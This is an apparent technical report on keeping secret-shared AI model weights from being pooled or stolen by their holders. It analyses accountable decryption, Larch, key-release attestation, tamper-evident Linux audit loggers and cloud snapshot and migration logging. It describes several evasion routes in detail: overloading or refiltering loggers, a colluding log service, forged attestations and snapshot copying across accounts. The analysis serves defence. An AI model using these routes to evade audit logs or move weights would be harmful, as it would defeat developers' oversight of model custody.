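The decryption key can be split among several trustees, as in transparent decryption, which *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyses. Each trustee stores the last log root it saw, and uses its part of the key only after verifying that the request is in the log and that entries have only been added since that root. A secret decryption then requires dishonest trustees who together hold enough of the key. Researchers have proposed the method for search warrants, vehicle data and data sharing between organisations.

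*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an inference service that follows the same order of events. The service may disclose data derived from a user only after a ledger has confirmed a declaration that names the user, the contents and the recipient. Each running instance is tied to one log's public key, which guards against split views. The design protects users' data rather than weights.

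Ryan later worked on a formal treatment. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, define three roles, which on a share server would be the developer who encrypts, the holder who decrypts and an auditor who judges. Write P for the policy on permitted decryptions, e for the actual circumstances of a decryption (who, when and in what order), and π for the evidence that it produces. Their ideal definition has two parts:

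- Non-repudiation. The attacker plays the decryptor, and wins if e violates P, the judge fails to punish it, and π truthfully reflects e. No feasible attacker may win with more than negligible probability.
- Non-frameability. The attacker may play anyone except an honest decryptor, and wins if the judge punishes that decryptor although e complies with P.

The condition that π must reflect e makes the ideal definition much weaker than it looks. A decryptor who withholds or fabricates the evidence doesn't meet the condition and so can't win the game. A system could therefore satisfy the definition while its users routinely decrypted in secret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that decryption happens on the decryptor's own machine, and that someone who withholds or falsifies π there will never be caught.

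They therefore add a trustee that holds the key and manages the evidence. A trustworthy trustee only has to supply working keys and truthful evidence. If the trustee might be corrupt, they also require that it be unable to read the encrypted data and that it run some risk of detection if its evidence is false.

The Portex system puts the trustee's key generator in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The sender encrypts each message to the recipient's name combined with a random serial number. The recipient doesn't learn the number until the message arrives, so they can't ask for the key in advance or reuse an old one, and each message needs its own log entry.

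Li and colleagues report that, with 300,000 entries in the log, decryption takes about 5.5 milliseconds and finding an improper decryption takes 69 milliseconds. The decryption figure looks optimistic, since their timings for the separate steps of one request add up to more than 60 milliseconds. Either decryption time would be trivial compared with the time the server then needs to load 8 TB.

### Larch

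Larch, a system for logging in to websites, gives the log service itself a share of the secret. In *Accountable authentication with privacy protection*, Dauterman, Lin and colleagues (2023) cite as motivation a breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms. An attacker had gained remote access to a computer at one of Okta's vendors. Okta feared that the breach might have affected 366 organisations, and it took three months to establish that it had affected two.

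Larch splits each login secret between the user's device and a log service, using the same additive method that split 37 into 82 and 55. To log in, the two run a joint computation that gives the device what it needs and gives the log service a record of the website's name, encrypted so that only the user can read it. The log service can't log in by itself, and Larch doesn't reveal to it which website the user visited. An attacker who takes over the device still needs the log service to log in, and so leaves a record.

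Larch supports FIDO2 (the standard behind passkeys and hardware security keys), temporary codes from authenticator apps, and passwords. Dauterman and colleagues measured the delay with a four-core client and an eight-core server.

| Method | Time per login | Does every later login need an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO2 | 150 ms | Yes |
| Temporary codes | 91 ms, plus 1.23 s of preparation | Every code does, but some websites accept the same code repeatedly for about a minute |
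| Passwords | 74 ms | No, only an attacker's first login to each website does |

With FIDO2, the website sends a new challenge at each login, and the device and log service sign it jointly. The signature can't be reused for the next login, and the complete signing key never exists in one place. A password stays the same, so an attacker who has obtained it once through larch can log in again without the log service.

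### The design applied to one share

Parts of these systems can be combined to protect secret-shared weights, though none of the systems does so itself. For example, suppose server A's share is 82. Before delivery, the developer draws a random key, say 47, and encrypts the share by adding the key, which gives 129, or 29 modulo 100. The developer then splits the key into 71 for holder A and 76 for a log service (71 + 76 = 147, or 47 modulo 100). It sends 29 and 71 to A and 76 to the log service, then destroys its own copies of the key and the share.

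A can subtract 71 from 29 to get −42, which is 58 modulo 100. This is the share plus the log service's 76, and it reveals no more about the share than one share reveals about the weight. In practice, the developer would encrypt all 8 TB with a standard cipher under a 32-byte key and split only that key.

To read its share, A goes through the following steps with the log service:

1. A creates a one-time pair of encryption keys. It signs a request that contains the public key, the name of the share, the machine, the account and the reason.
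2. The log service verifies the signature and adds the request to the log.
3. The log service signs a checkpoint that covers the new entry, sends it to the developer and waits for an acknowledgement.
4. The log service encrypts 76 with A's one-time public key and sends it to A, with a proof that the entry is in the log.
5. A computes 58 − 76 = −18, which is 82 modulo 100.

The log service must not release its part before the developer has the checkpoint. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave a read without an entry, and the developer would not know to ask about it. In the order above, a crash can only leave an entry for a read that never happened, which the developer can ask A about.

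A's signature on the request also protects A, because a log service would have to forge the signature to falsely attribute a read to A.

The design also makes A depend on the log service. If the service is down when A's server restarts, A can't load its share and the model stops running. Dauterman and colleagues deal with the same risk by letting users enrol with n log services and require any t of them for a login. An auditor then needs access to n − t + 1 services to be sure of seeing every login. With five services and a threshold of three, for example, any three that took part in a release include at least one of any three that the auditor can reach.

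### Why a first decryption must have an entry

Suppose that A has just decrypted its share for the first time. Before the log service released its number, A had only 29 and 71, which are equally consistent with every possible share. A had a one in a hundred chance of guessing 82. With a real cipher, it would have had to break the cipher or guess a 256-bit key. So A must have had the log service's 76, which the service sends only after it has written the entry and the developer has acknowledged the checkpoint. The entry therefore existed before the decryption, and nobody can remove it later without contradicting the checkpoint.

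The argument relies on these assumptions:

- Nobody at A saw the share before the developer encrypted it, and nobody has leaked the developer's copies of the share or the key.
- The cipher is secure, and the developer chose the key and its split at random.
- The log service always writes the entry first, and nobody steals its part of the key.
- The developer keeps its checkpoints and sees the same log as everyone else.

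Even if A is dishonest, has root access from the first day, runs whatever software it likes and has only conspirators on its staff, its first decryption still needs a log entry. By contrast, designs that rely on erased keys protect an entry only if the server was honest when it wrote that entry.

If the cipher were broken, A could read its share without creating a log entry, but it would still have only one share, which reveals nothing about the weights.

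The proof doesn't cover the details of the entry. Several people at A may have access to the signing key, and A can still give a false reason.

### What happens after the first decryption

The argument does not cover a second read. If the servers run the model jointly, the share stays in A's memory after start-up, and A can copy it from there without contacting the log service. If A's server starts on 3 March and restarts on 28 March, the log has two entries, both for legitimate start-ups, whether or not A made a copy in between.

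A decrypted share is like a password in this respect. Dauterman and colleagues defend larch's weaker guarantee for passwords by arguing that, after a compromise, users mainly want to know whether an attacker got into an account at all. The same argument applies to a share that nobody is supposed to open, such as a backup in storage. If a year passes without an entry, the developer has good evidence that nobody decrypted the share, and so nobody combined it with other shares. But a server that runs the model must decrypt its share, so the log always has at least one entry, and the developer can't tell whether anyone then copied the decrypted share.

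Encrypted delivery may make large transfers a less useful sign of copying. An encrypted share looks harmless without its key, so A could send it to B openly and call it an off-site backup. After the next routine start-up, A would need to send B only the 32-byte key. A developer that relies on limits to outgoing traffic would have to treat encrypted copies as seriously as readable ones.

Every use of a share could require the log service, as every FIDO2 login does, if A never recovered 82. A would keep 58 and the log service would keep 24, which add up to 82, and the two would run A's part of the model jointly. The log service would then need as much memory as A and would have to take part in every step of inference. It would in effect be another share holder, with the same opportunity to pool shares. This would also add memory and computation to a method that is already very slow for large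 models.

### Copies from before the log, re-sharing and short-lived keys

A may also have an unencrypted copy of its share from before the logging began. This is likely if the developer adds the log service to a system that is already running, because A will already have stored its share unencrypted for months. Larch has similar gaps. It assumes that the user's device had not been compromised when the user registered with a website, and an attacker who steals a password from the website itself can log in without creating a log entry.

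The developer can make old copies useless by re-sharing the weights. To do this, the developer draws another random number, say 30, adds it to A's share and subtracts it from B's, keeping only the last two digits. A now has 12 and B has 25, which still add up to 37. A's old 82 and B's new 25 add up to 107, which gives 7 instead of 37. The developer can then encrypt the new shares and register their keys with the log service.

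This works if B has erased its old share. If B kept 55, then 82 and 55 still add up to 37, because re-sharing doesn't change the weight. Any set of shares from the same period will rebuild the model if it reaches the threshold. Re-sharing stops an intruder who steals A's share in March and B's in June, and it stops one dishonest holder whose partner erases its old shares, but it doesn't stop two holders who both keep their old shares.

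Re-sharing more often doesn't change this, even if the developer replaces the shares faster than anyone can copy 8 TB. Because the developer splits each weight separately, A and B could copy one small block of weights per period, as long as they both copied the same block in the same period.

Keys can also be short-lived. If the developer encrypts the share under a new key every day, A has to make a request every morning, and the developer can cut A off within a day by telling the log service to refuse. If the log service deletes its part of an old key, an encrypted copy on a lost disk becomes permanently unreadable, provided nobody saved the complete key. Larch disables a lost phone in a similar way, by having the user's new device and the log service re-share the login secrets and the log service delete its old parts. A daily schedule also makes an intruder's request easier to notice, since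 it would be the second that day.

But a holder that wants to pool shares can copy its own after any one of the 365 releases a year, and its log for the year would be the same as an honest holder's. An expired key also doesn't remove the decrypted share from A's memory. A itself has to erase it.

### A log service that takes part in the theft

The proof assumed that the log service writes an entry before every release. If the log service colludes with A, it can send 76 over a private line and write nothing. The developer can't detect this, for the same reason that it can't detect A sending its share to B. A and B could previously steal the model by themselves, but with this design they also need the log service's help. If A owns the log service or can give its staff orders, the design loses that advantage for A's share, so it is very important to choose an independent custodian.

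Splitting the log service's part of the key among several services further raises the number of dishonest services A would need. With a threshold of three out of five, A would need three. Using the same service for every holder is riskier, because one corrupt service could release the keys to all the shares.

Li and colleagues try to catch a dishonest trustee with inspectors who pose as ordinary users. An inspector asks for a key and then checks the log for an entry. If the key works but the entry is missing, the trustee has suppressed evidence. An entry without a working key also indicates a fault. These tests can catch a trustee that misbehaves towards everyone, but a log service that broke the rules only for A would pass them.

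Portex can also expose a trustee that secretly makes a key and hides both the key and its log entry. When a user requests a key, they commit to a random number that the trustee never sees. The finished key depends on this number, so a key the trustee makes secretly will almost certainly differ from the user's. Anyone who finds the second key can prove that the trustee cheated. Li and colleagues accept that detection depends on chance, since somebody has to come across the key. A log service colluding with A would have little reason to let anyone find it.

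The snitching scheme of Dziembowski and colleagues might deter such a conspiracy, but it doesn't produce a record of the read.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

An entry at start-up is more informative if the holder can't read its own server's memory. Suppose the share, 82, is readable only inside a trusted execution environment. The entry could then identify the program that received it, and A could copy the share only by breaking the hardware or finding a weakness in that program.

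In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in such environments, published a standard for this kind of key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers who let customers run a model on the customers' own infrastructure, and it covers complete weights rather than shares. It consists of a preliminary specification, a Python software kit and a public set of tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

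The weights arrive encrypted, with a policy that lists which software may have the key. The developer and a custodian both sign the policy, and the custodian operates the key broker. When a server starts, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The server's protected program asks the broker for a challenge that is valid only once.
2. The processor, and if required the graphics chip, signs a statement that contains the challenge, a measurement of the running program (in effect its fingerprint) and a temporary public key. This signed statement is called an attestation.
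3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, whether the statement is fresh and whether the policy lists the measurement.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the program with the temporary key can open it.

The temporary key stops an impostor from getting a usable key by passing on somebody else's attestation. OPAQUE told Pogorelec's publication that it had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

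The public demonstration tests only how the broker decides whether to release a key, not whether anyone could extract one. It runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with invented attestations and a placeholder for the key. It loads no weights and uses no protected hardware. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes running it with two measurements, one for the approved program and one for a modified program. The broker released the placeholder to the approved program and refused the modified one.

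All 91 checks in the test suite passed, but they use made-up certificates and do not cryptographically verify the graphics chips, where a large model would do most of its computing. Siddique calls the run a self-test rather than independent certification. Pogorelec points out that confirming the hardware requires a separate test on the machine the developer intends to use.

Even on real hardware, a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique writes, "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." For a share server, the developer would have to review the program for every route by which a share could leave, including backups and debugging tools.

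The standard also requires the program to renew its authorisation regularly. If the authorisation lapses, the program must stop serving the model and wipe its key. This works like the short key lifetime, except that the approved program does the wiping, so the developer need not rely on the holder's staff. But the Agentic AI Foundation article cautions that a change of state in the Python software doesn't prove that a production server has cleared its memory.

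In the exchange Pogorelec and Siddique describe, the broker's decision depends on the state of the machine and does not require an outside log entry. A developer could add that requirement by having the log service act as the broker. The service would write the attestation into the log, wait for the developer to acknowledge the checkpoint and only then release its part of the key. Each entry would then identify both the program that received the share and the account that requested it.

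However, the holder has the machine in its own building and can attack the chip for as long as it likes. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Nobody can tell from a valid signature whether it came from the chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's signing key. If A extracted that key, it could sign an attestation for an approved program that wasn't running and receive the key to its share on an ordinary computer. The log would then contain a timely, properly signed entry recording a release to a protected program that never ran.

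## Experiments on logs kept by servers whose administrators turn hostile

A log service that withholds part of a key records when server A first decrypts its share. If A then stores the decrypted share, only the log kept by A's own operating system can record later reads. Since 2020, researchers have built several such operating-system logs and tested them against attackers who gain root access while the log is running, but none of the tests covers a server whose owner was hostile from the start.

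### From a read to a log entry

All the systems tested run on Linux. A Linux program reads a file by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. It makes one call to open the file and usually many more to read it. A record of a call reaches the log in several steps:

1. The kernel carries out the call.
2. A filter checks whether the administrator wants a record of this type of call.
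3. If so, the kernel creates a record of the time, the program, the user and the details of the call, and puts it in a buffer in memory.
4. A separate program, the logger, collects records from the buffer and writes them to disk.
5. If the administrator has set up a remote copy, the logger also sends the records to another machine.

The program that made the call normally doesn't wait for the last two steps, because waiting would slow it down too much. In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado found that a server could send data to a storage device up to 78 times faster in blocks of one megabyte than in blocks of 512 bytes, and most records are smaller than 512 bytes. Since a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second, loggers send them in batches, and each record spends some time in memory first.

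### The race for the buffer

Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, showed that attackers can exploit the delay between an event and its record reaching the log, which was 25 to 250 milliseconds. An attacker who gained root access in that time could remove the record from the buffer, and earlier tamper-evident designs didn't detect the removal because they protected a record only once it reached the log. Paccagnella and colleagues tested this with a realistic break-in that generated 176 records, and counted how many the attacker intercepted at four levels of load.

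KennyLoggings is a modified kernel that tags each record on creation, before the record enters the buffer, and then replaces the key. The attacker can still delete the record, but an auditor will detect the deletion. Tagging added 340 nanoseconds per event, and programs that generate many records ran 8% to 11% slower. Reading a single byte took 20% to 48% longer, and the delay grew with the number of threads because only one thread could tag a record at a time. QuickLog2, which another group published in 2022, uses faster cryptography and keeps one tag for the whole log.

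### A separate device for the log

Tags reveal that a record is missing but can't restore it. Ahmad and colleagues designed HardLog to move records out of the attacker's reach quickly. Their $120 prototype was a small computer with its own drive, connected to the server by USB. The device accepts new records but deletes old ones only when a remote administrator sends an authenticated command.

HardLog treats 11 types of system call as critical, including those that start programs or change permissions, because attackers mostly use these to take control. The server pauses a critical call until the device has received every record so far. For 33 other types, including opening and reading files, the server carries on and sends the records shortly afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues measured the delay by running 12 threads that made system calls as fast as possible, repeating the test 1,000 times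 for each buffer size. Every record reached the device within 15 milliseconds with a 1 MB buffer and within 83 milliseconds with a 10 MB buffer. Ordinary applications ran 6.3% slower on average with the 1 MB buffer.

On a share server, opening the share is the most important event to record, so it should count as critical. HardLog classifies system calls by type, and programs constantly open other files, so HardLog would need a rule for that one file. Emptying a full 1 MB buffer took about 6 milliseconds, a negligible delay for a file that the holder opens a few times a month.

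Ahmad and colleagues state that analysts found evidence of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations. They cite a ZDNet news article by C. Cimpanu and don't say how many investigations there were or what counted as tampering. The figure predates HardLog's publication in 2022, so it is a poor guide to current attacks. It may also not be a share of investigations. Paccagnella and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the security company Carbon Black in which 75% of incident response specialists called logs the most valuable evidence in an investigation. If the 72% came from a similar survey, it could be the share of specialists who had ever encountered tampering. Either way, it concerns intruders and doesn't indicate how often organisations falsify their own logs.

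### How many records wait in memory

Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit*, measured how many records an attacker could erase by stopping the logger. They stopped a test program at random moments and counted how many of its records the logger had not yet written. Auditd, the standard Linux audit logger, had about 79,000 unwritten records in one test and 88,000 in another. Sysdig, another widely used tool, had 52,000 and 70,000, and the research system CamFlow had 435,000 and 280,000.

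eAudit, the researchers' own logger, had an average of 426 records waiting on single-core workloads and about 1,000 on 12 cores. Its records are smaller than auditd's (an average of 17 bytes versus 850 in a simulated mail server), and it writes records of high-priority system calls early. By default, reads and writes are in the second-lowest of its eight priority groups, but users can change this.

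In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar later reported that records waited in eAudit's buffers for about 75 milliseconds on a busy machine, but for close to 10 seconds on average on an idle one, and occasionally for almost 100 seconds. Each processor core had its own small buffer and emptied it only when that core handled another system call. A server that only stores a share is idle most of the time, so the record of someone reading the share could wait long enough for an attacker to delete it.

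### Nitro

Nitro, the system whose encrypted tags expose truncation, also tags each record as the kernel creates it. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, so unlike KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, it doesn't require administrators to modify the kernel. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so the cores don't wait for each other. Because Nitro tags records immediately, it can leave them in memory longer and write them to disk in larger batches.

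Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 GB of memory, running Ubuntu 22.04 on an AMD EPYC 9654 server. They recorded 68 types of system call and ran each experiment 30 times. The experiments included seven stress tests and a second set of tests with ordinary software such as Firefox, the Nginx web server and the Redis database. The table gives the percentage of log data that each system lost in the stress tests with 16 threads, the heaviest load. Zhao and colleagues made "eAudit with tags" by adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit.

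| Stress test | QuickLog2 | eAudit with tags | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 93.9 | 35.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Repeated shell commands | 90.0 | 29.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Archiving files | 96.4 | 40.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Listing files | 98.0 | 48.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Web server | 95.2 | 34.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Continuous reads and writes | 98.0 | 52.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

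Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that other logging systems lost 31% to 98% of their data under the same conditions. Those figures are QuickLog2's, and both versions of eAudit lost less in every test. QuickLog2 extends auditd, which discards records under load, and machines running QuickLog2 often crashed during the mail-server test. eAudit lost less than 5% in every test without tags but up to 52% with Nitro's tags, which suggests that tagging can cause losses if the rest of the logger isn't designed for it.

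Zhao and colleagues also report that Nitro performs 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary software. These factors compare the processor time that logging adds, not the speed of the whole program. If one logger adds 100% to a program's processor time and another adds 5%, the second is 20 times better by this measure, but the program runs only about twice as fast. The stress-test range matches Nitro's results against NoDrop, which protects its log with a memory-isolation feature of Intel processors and loses no records. Nitro's overhead was more than 10 times lower than NoDrop's on average, and up to 25 times lower. QuickLog2's overhead ranged from 16% to 895% and was up to 30 times Nitro's.

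Zhao and colleagues tested detection by tampering with logs from two known attack scenarios, 20 times each. The auditor's check detected the changes every time and correctly identified the unaltered records.

Zhao and colleagues also built Nitro-R, a faster variant that drops a record if the same program made an identical call within the past second. In the stress tests it removed 88% of records as redundant. A program that copies a share in equal blocks can make the same call millions of times. Nitro-R might then keep only one record per second, and an auditor would be unable to tell how much of the share the program had read. They recommend ordinary Nitro where the log's integrity matters more than speed.

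### WinSeal

WinSeal, which Mishra and Sekar built on eAudit, combines tags with fast delivery to a remote server. The name refers to the "tamper window", the time in which an attacker can still remove a record. To find out how short the window had to be, Mishra and Sekar looked at 15 recent vulnerabilities that give ordinary users root access and timed the three fastest attacks, which took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to gain root access and stop the logger.

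In WinSeal, active cores empty the buffers of idle ones, and a background program triggers this when the whole machine is idle. At least 90% of the measured delays were under 5 milliseconds on both busy and idle machines. Programs ran 9.5% slower on average, or 15% slower with tags. The tags mainly help when the network fails, because records then accumulate on the server, where an attacker could delete them.

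Mishra and Sekar report a lower overhead for Nitro, 6%, but criticise how long it keeps records in memory. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Nitro moved records out of its first buffer every 200 milliseconds and out of its second every second. Mishra and Sekar say its tamper window is about a thousand times as long as WinSeal's. If an attacker deletes records in that time, the auditor can detect the deletion but can't find out what the records contained.

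### Lost records and deleted records

Suppose an auditor receives records 5,001 to 5,040 from server A, but number 5,017 is missing. The auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether somebody deleted the record of a read or the logger dropped a harmless record when the server was busy.

High losses make the log almost useless as evidence that nobody read the share. If losses occurred at random, a single read during the mail-server test would have had a 94% chance of being missing from QuickLog2's log and about a 1 in 270 chance of being missing from Nitro's. Sekar and colleagues point out that attackers can improve their odds by waiting for a busy period or creating one with harmless-looking activity. A share holder can do this more easily than an intruder, because it decides what else the server runs. It could overload the logger on purpose and then truthfully tell the developer that the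 logger had dropped records.

A lost record can also make every later tag check fail in KennyLoggings and QuickLog2. The logger and the auditor both move to the next key after each record, so after a loss the auditor uses the wrong key. Ahmad and colleagues add that an ordinary system crash can cause a failed check, which gives administrators a false alarm. WinSeal numbers its records and ties each key to a number, so the auditor can still verify the records after a gap. Mishra and Sekar leave administrators to decide whether a gap indicates an attack.

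On a share server, the simplest remedy is to make programs wait when the buffer is full. HardLog does this, and administrators can configure auditd to do the same. The delay would be a serious drawback on a busy web server, but it would be acceptable on a server that only stores a share. The developer and the holder could then agree in advance that any missing number counts as an unexplained read.

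### Comparing the systems

The overhead of these systems depends heavily on the workload. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 each had overheads of around 10% in their developers' tests, and Mishra and Sekar got similar results with the same light workloads. In one of these, QuickLog2 had to record only 4,000 events a second. Under much heavier loads, the two systems made programs 6 to 10 times slower on one core, and the overhead reached about 3,000% on eight cores. The overheads in the table come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

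| System | What it relies on | What the auditor can detect or recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | An honest kernel until the attacker gains root access | Changes to earlier records, but not truncation | 8–11% in its developers' tests |
| QuickLog2 | The same | That someone changed the log, but not where | About 10% in its developers' tests; 16–895% in Nitro's |
| HardLog | The same, plus a separate device | All records up to 15 milliseconds before the takeover | 6.3%, plus the device |
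| eAudit | The same, plus safe storage for the log | Most earlier records; no tags to reveal changes | 8.4% in WinSeal's tests |
| Nitro | An honest kernel until the attacker gains root access | Changes and truncation, and which records are intact | 6% according to Mishra and Sekar |
| WinSeal | The same, plus a remote server | Almost all earlier records, and gaps in the rest | 9.5%, or 15% with tags |

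### How far the results apply to weight shares

The results apply most directly when an intruder breaks into an honest holder's server, because the intruder starts without root access, as in the experiments, and the holder wants an accurate log. Overhead hardly matters on a server that only stores a share, so the holder can choose a logging system for its short delay and low losses. The holder can also record fewer events. Reading 8 TB in one-megabyte blocks takes 8 million calls, which would fill 6.8 GB in auditd's format at 850 bytes per record. Recording only when a program opens the file reduces this to one record, but the log then doesn't show how much of the share the program read.

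The experiments are less informative about a holder's own administrator, who already has root access and doesn't need to win a race. If the administrator opens the share while WinSeal is running, the record will probably reach the remote server before they can delete it. But they could stop the logger or change its filter first. The remote server would still have the earlier records, and a sudden stop in messages might look suspicious if they normally arrived at regular intervals.

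The designs do not protect against a holder organisation that plans to pool its share. Ahmad and colleagues assume that the machine is honestly configured and has no backdoors before the attack. Mishra and Sekar assume that no attacker has root access when logging begins or for a few seconds afterwards. A hostile owner has root access from the beginning, chooses the kernel, writes the filter, decides when the logger starts, and can read the disk from beneath the operating system. If the kernel never records the read, there is nothing to tag or send, and the auditor will find no gap.

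HardLog's device would give the developer some protection if the developer acted as the remote administrator, because the holder could not delete records already stored on the device. But the holder's server would still determine which records were sent. The device would also be in the holder's building, and Ahmad and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis.

None of these experiments gave the attacker control of the machine's configuration. In a suitable test, one team would set up and run a share server and secretly copy the share in some weeks. A second team would receive only the logs and try to identify those weeks. If the first team could configure the filter to ignore its own copying, the second team should do no better than chance, no matter how good the tags were.

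## Reads through hypervisors, snapshots and backups

An honestly configured logger still misses reads made beneath the operating system. If server A is a virtual machine, the hypervisor can copy A's memory and disks without making a system call on A, so even the best of the tested loggers would have no event to record.

Any record of the copying has to come from the platform, meaning the hypervisor, the storage system and the software that manages them. If holder A rents its server, the platform belongs to a cloud provider. If A runs virtual machines on its own hardware, it also operates the platform, so the server's log and the platform's log both belong to the organisation the developer is trying to check.

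### Hypervisors that read memory

The hypervisor maps each block of memory that a virtual machine's kernel manages to a block of the real machine's memory, and it keeps the table of these mappings. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can use that table to read any block directly. Reading doesn't change the contents or interrupt the kernel, so the virtual machine's log gets no entry. A server that runs the model jointly with others is always exposed to such reads because its share stays in memory.

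The platform's log contains whatever the hypervisor's operator chooses to record about its own staff. What those staff can do varies between platforms. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, writes that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. Liguori is an executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells an alternative, but Wilke (2025) similarly writes in a doctoral dissertation on protected hardware that cloud providers can access all the data they process. Both statements describe what the usual design permits and are not evidence that a provider's employee has read a customer's memory.

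Encrypting A's disk doesn't prevent this kind of read, because the server has to decrypt the share before computing with it. Preventing it requires encrypting the memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have.

### Live migration

Providers also copy memory as a matter of routine. When a physical machine needs repair or an update, the provider can move a running virtual machine to another host without shutting it down. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* describes three stages:

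1. The virtual machine keeps running on the old host while the platform copies all of its memory to the new one and tracks which parts have changed since.
2. The platform pauses the virtual machine, usually for much less than a second, and sends the remaining changes.
3. The virtual machine resumes on the new host, and the platform deletes the old copy once the network has caught up.

Google describes the migration as transparent to the guest operating system. The guest is notified beforehand, though, and its clock can jump forward by up to five seconds, so A's log might contain signs of the migration. The log would not contain a read of the share, even though the platform copied every byte of the share that was in memory.

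The platform's record is better, because Google Cloud reports each migration as a system event that the customer can look up. A virtual machine with a physical host to itself goes through planned maintenance about every four to six weeks, so one that the holder has set to migrate would generate roughly 9 to 13 of these entries a year. Each entry shows that the platform copied the memory for maintenance, but it would look the same if somebody at the provider had kept the old copy. The design makes keeping the old copy possible, but only the migration copying itself is a documented daily practice.

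Live migration affects only some share servers. Google stops virtual machines with graphics chips during maintenance instead of migrating them, and a server running a large model would normally need those chips. A server that only stores a share may have little of it in memory. But if the virtual machine uses drives inside the physical host, Google moves their contents too, except on one machine type with more than 18 tebibytes of such storage. An 8 TB share on those drives would usually move with the server.

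### Disk snapshots

Cloud servers often keep their data on disks that they reach over the provider's network. The storage system can save the state of such a disk at one moment, called a snapshot, and later build a new disk from it. This happens outside the server, so A's log has no entry for the snapshot.

Disk encryption on AWS protects against a thief who steals the physical drives, but anyone with permission to attach a disk and use its key can read the data. AWS generates a separate data key for each disk and stores it beside the disk in encrypted form. When someone attaches the disk to a server, AWS's key service decrypts the data key, and the hypervisor uses it from then on. The server's operating system reads and writes as if the disk weren't encrypted. By default, AWS manages the main key that protects the data keys. A customer can instead create and manage its own main key and decide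 which accounts may use it, though AWS's systems still do the decrypting.

If A's server itself encrypts the share before writing it to disk, a snapshot contains only the encrypted share. Anyone who copies the snapshot still needs the key, which the storage system never had. This protection fails if the key is stored on the same disk or if the server writes the decrypted share there.

The three largest cloud providers log snapshot activity somewhat differently. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, separates management events, which are changes to resources, from data events, which are reads and writes of their contents. Management events show when someone created, copied or shared a snapshot. AWS logs them by default and keeps them for 90 days in an event history that it describes as immutable. Customers who want to keep them longer must set up a separate record.

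Reads of a snapshot's contents are data events. Software can read a snapshot in blocks of 512 kibibytes without turning it into a disk. AWS introduced this ability mainly for companies that make backup products. Customers could not log these reads in CloudTrail until July 2021, when AWS (2021) announced the feature. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers still have to turn this logging on and pay extra for it. Even then, AWS does not send the owner the data events when another account reads blocks from a snapshot the owner has shared with it.

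Customers of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, can copy a disk out of the platform by creating a read-only link, according to Microsoft's FAQ on disks. Azure's Activity Log records the link's creation as "Get Disk SAS URI", and Microsoft sets up an alert for that entry in a walkthrough on preventing data theft. The security company Datadog has a similar detection rule for exported snapshots, *Azure snapshot export URI created*. Datadog warns that anyone with the link can use it, so the account named in the log entry may not belong to the person who made the copy. The rule is a precaution against a known technique and not a report of an incident.

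If the copier sends the data to an Azure storage account, that account could log its arrival, but Microsoft leaves storage account logs off by default. Microsoft also describes how customers can block exports altogether, either with a setting on each disk and snapshot or by creating staff roles without the permissions to export. These measures would stop a junior administrator at holder A, but not A's management, which can have them changed.

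Google broadly follows the same pattern as AWS. Google Cloud's *Viewing activity logs* states that activity logging is on by default for every project that uses its virtual machines, and creating a snapshot is the sort of change these logs cover. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* describes separate logs for access to data, which Google writes only if the customer has enabled them. An archived 2019 list of the operations Google Cloud audited for virtual machines included only one under reading data, which was fetching the text output of a server's console and did not involve disks.

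Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for creating snapshots, notes that a snapshot can belong to a different project from its source disk. An auditor with access only to the project that contains A's server might therefore miss the snapshot.

### An 8 TB share copied by snapshot

Suppose server A runs on AWS and stores its 8 TB share on a disk encrypted with a key that holder A manages. Someone with administrative rights in A's account copies the disk to a second account. The table shows where each action leaves a record, assuming default settings.

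| Action | Record in A's cloud account | Record on server A |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the snapshot | One management event | None |
| Letting the second account use the key | One management event | None |
| Sharing the snapshot | One management event | None |
| Making a new disk from it in the second account | Possibly some entries for the use of A's key | None |
| Reading all 8 TB on another machine | None | None |

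According to AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot*, sharing an encrypted snapshot also requires sharing its key. AWS doesn't let customers share snapshots encrypted under its default key. The need for the key makes the copying easier to notice, because records of a key's use include an identifier that AWS attaches for the disk or snapshot. But the second account can re-encrypt its copy under its own key. Opening the copy then no longer involves A's key, so it doesn't appear in A's key records.

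At most a few platform events therefore record the theft of the entire share. Server A logs nothing when the thief reads the restored copy, because the read happens on another machine. That machine might log the read, but the thief controls the machine.

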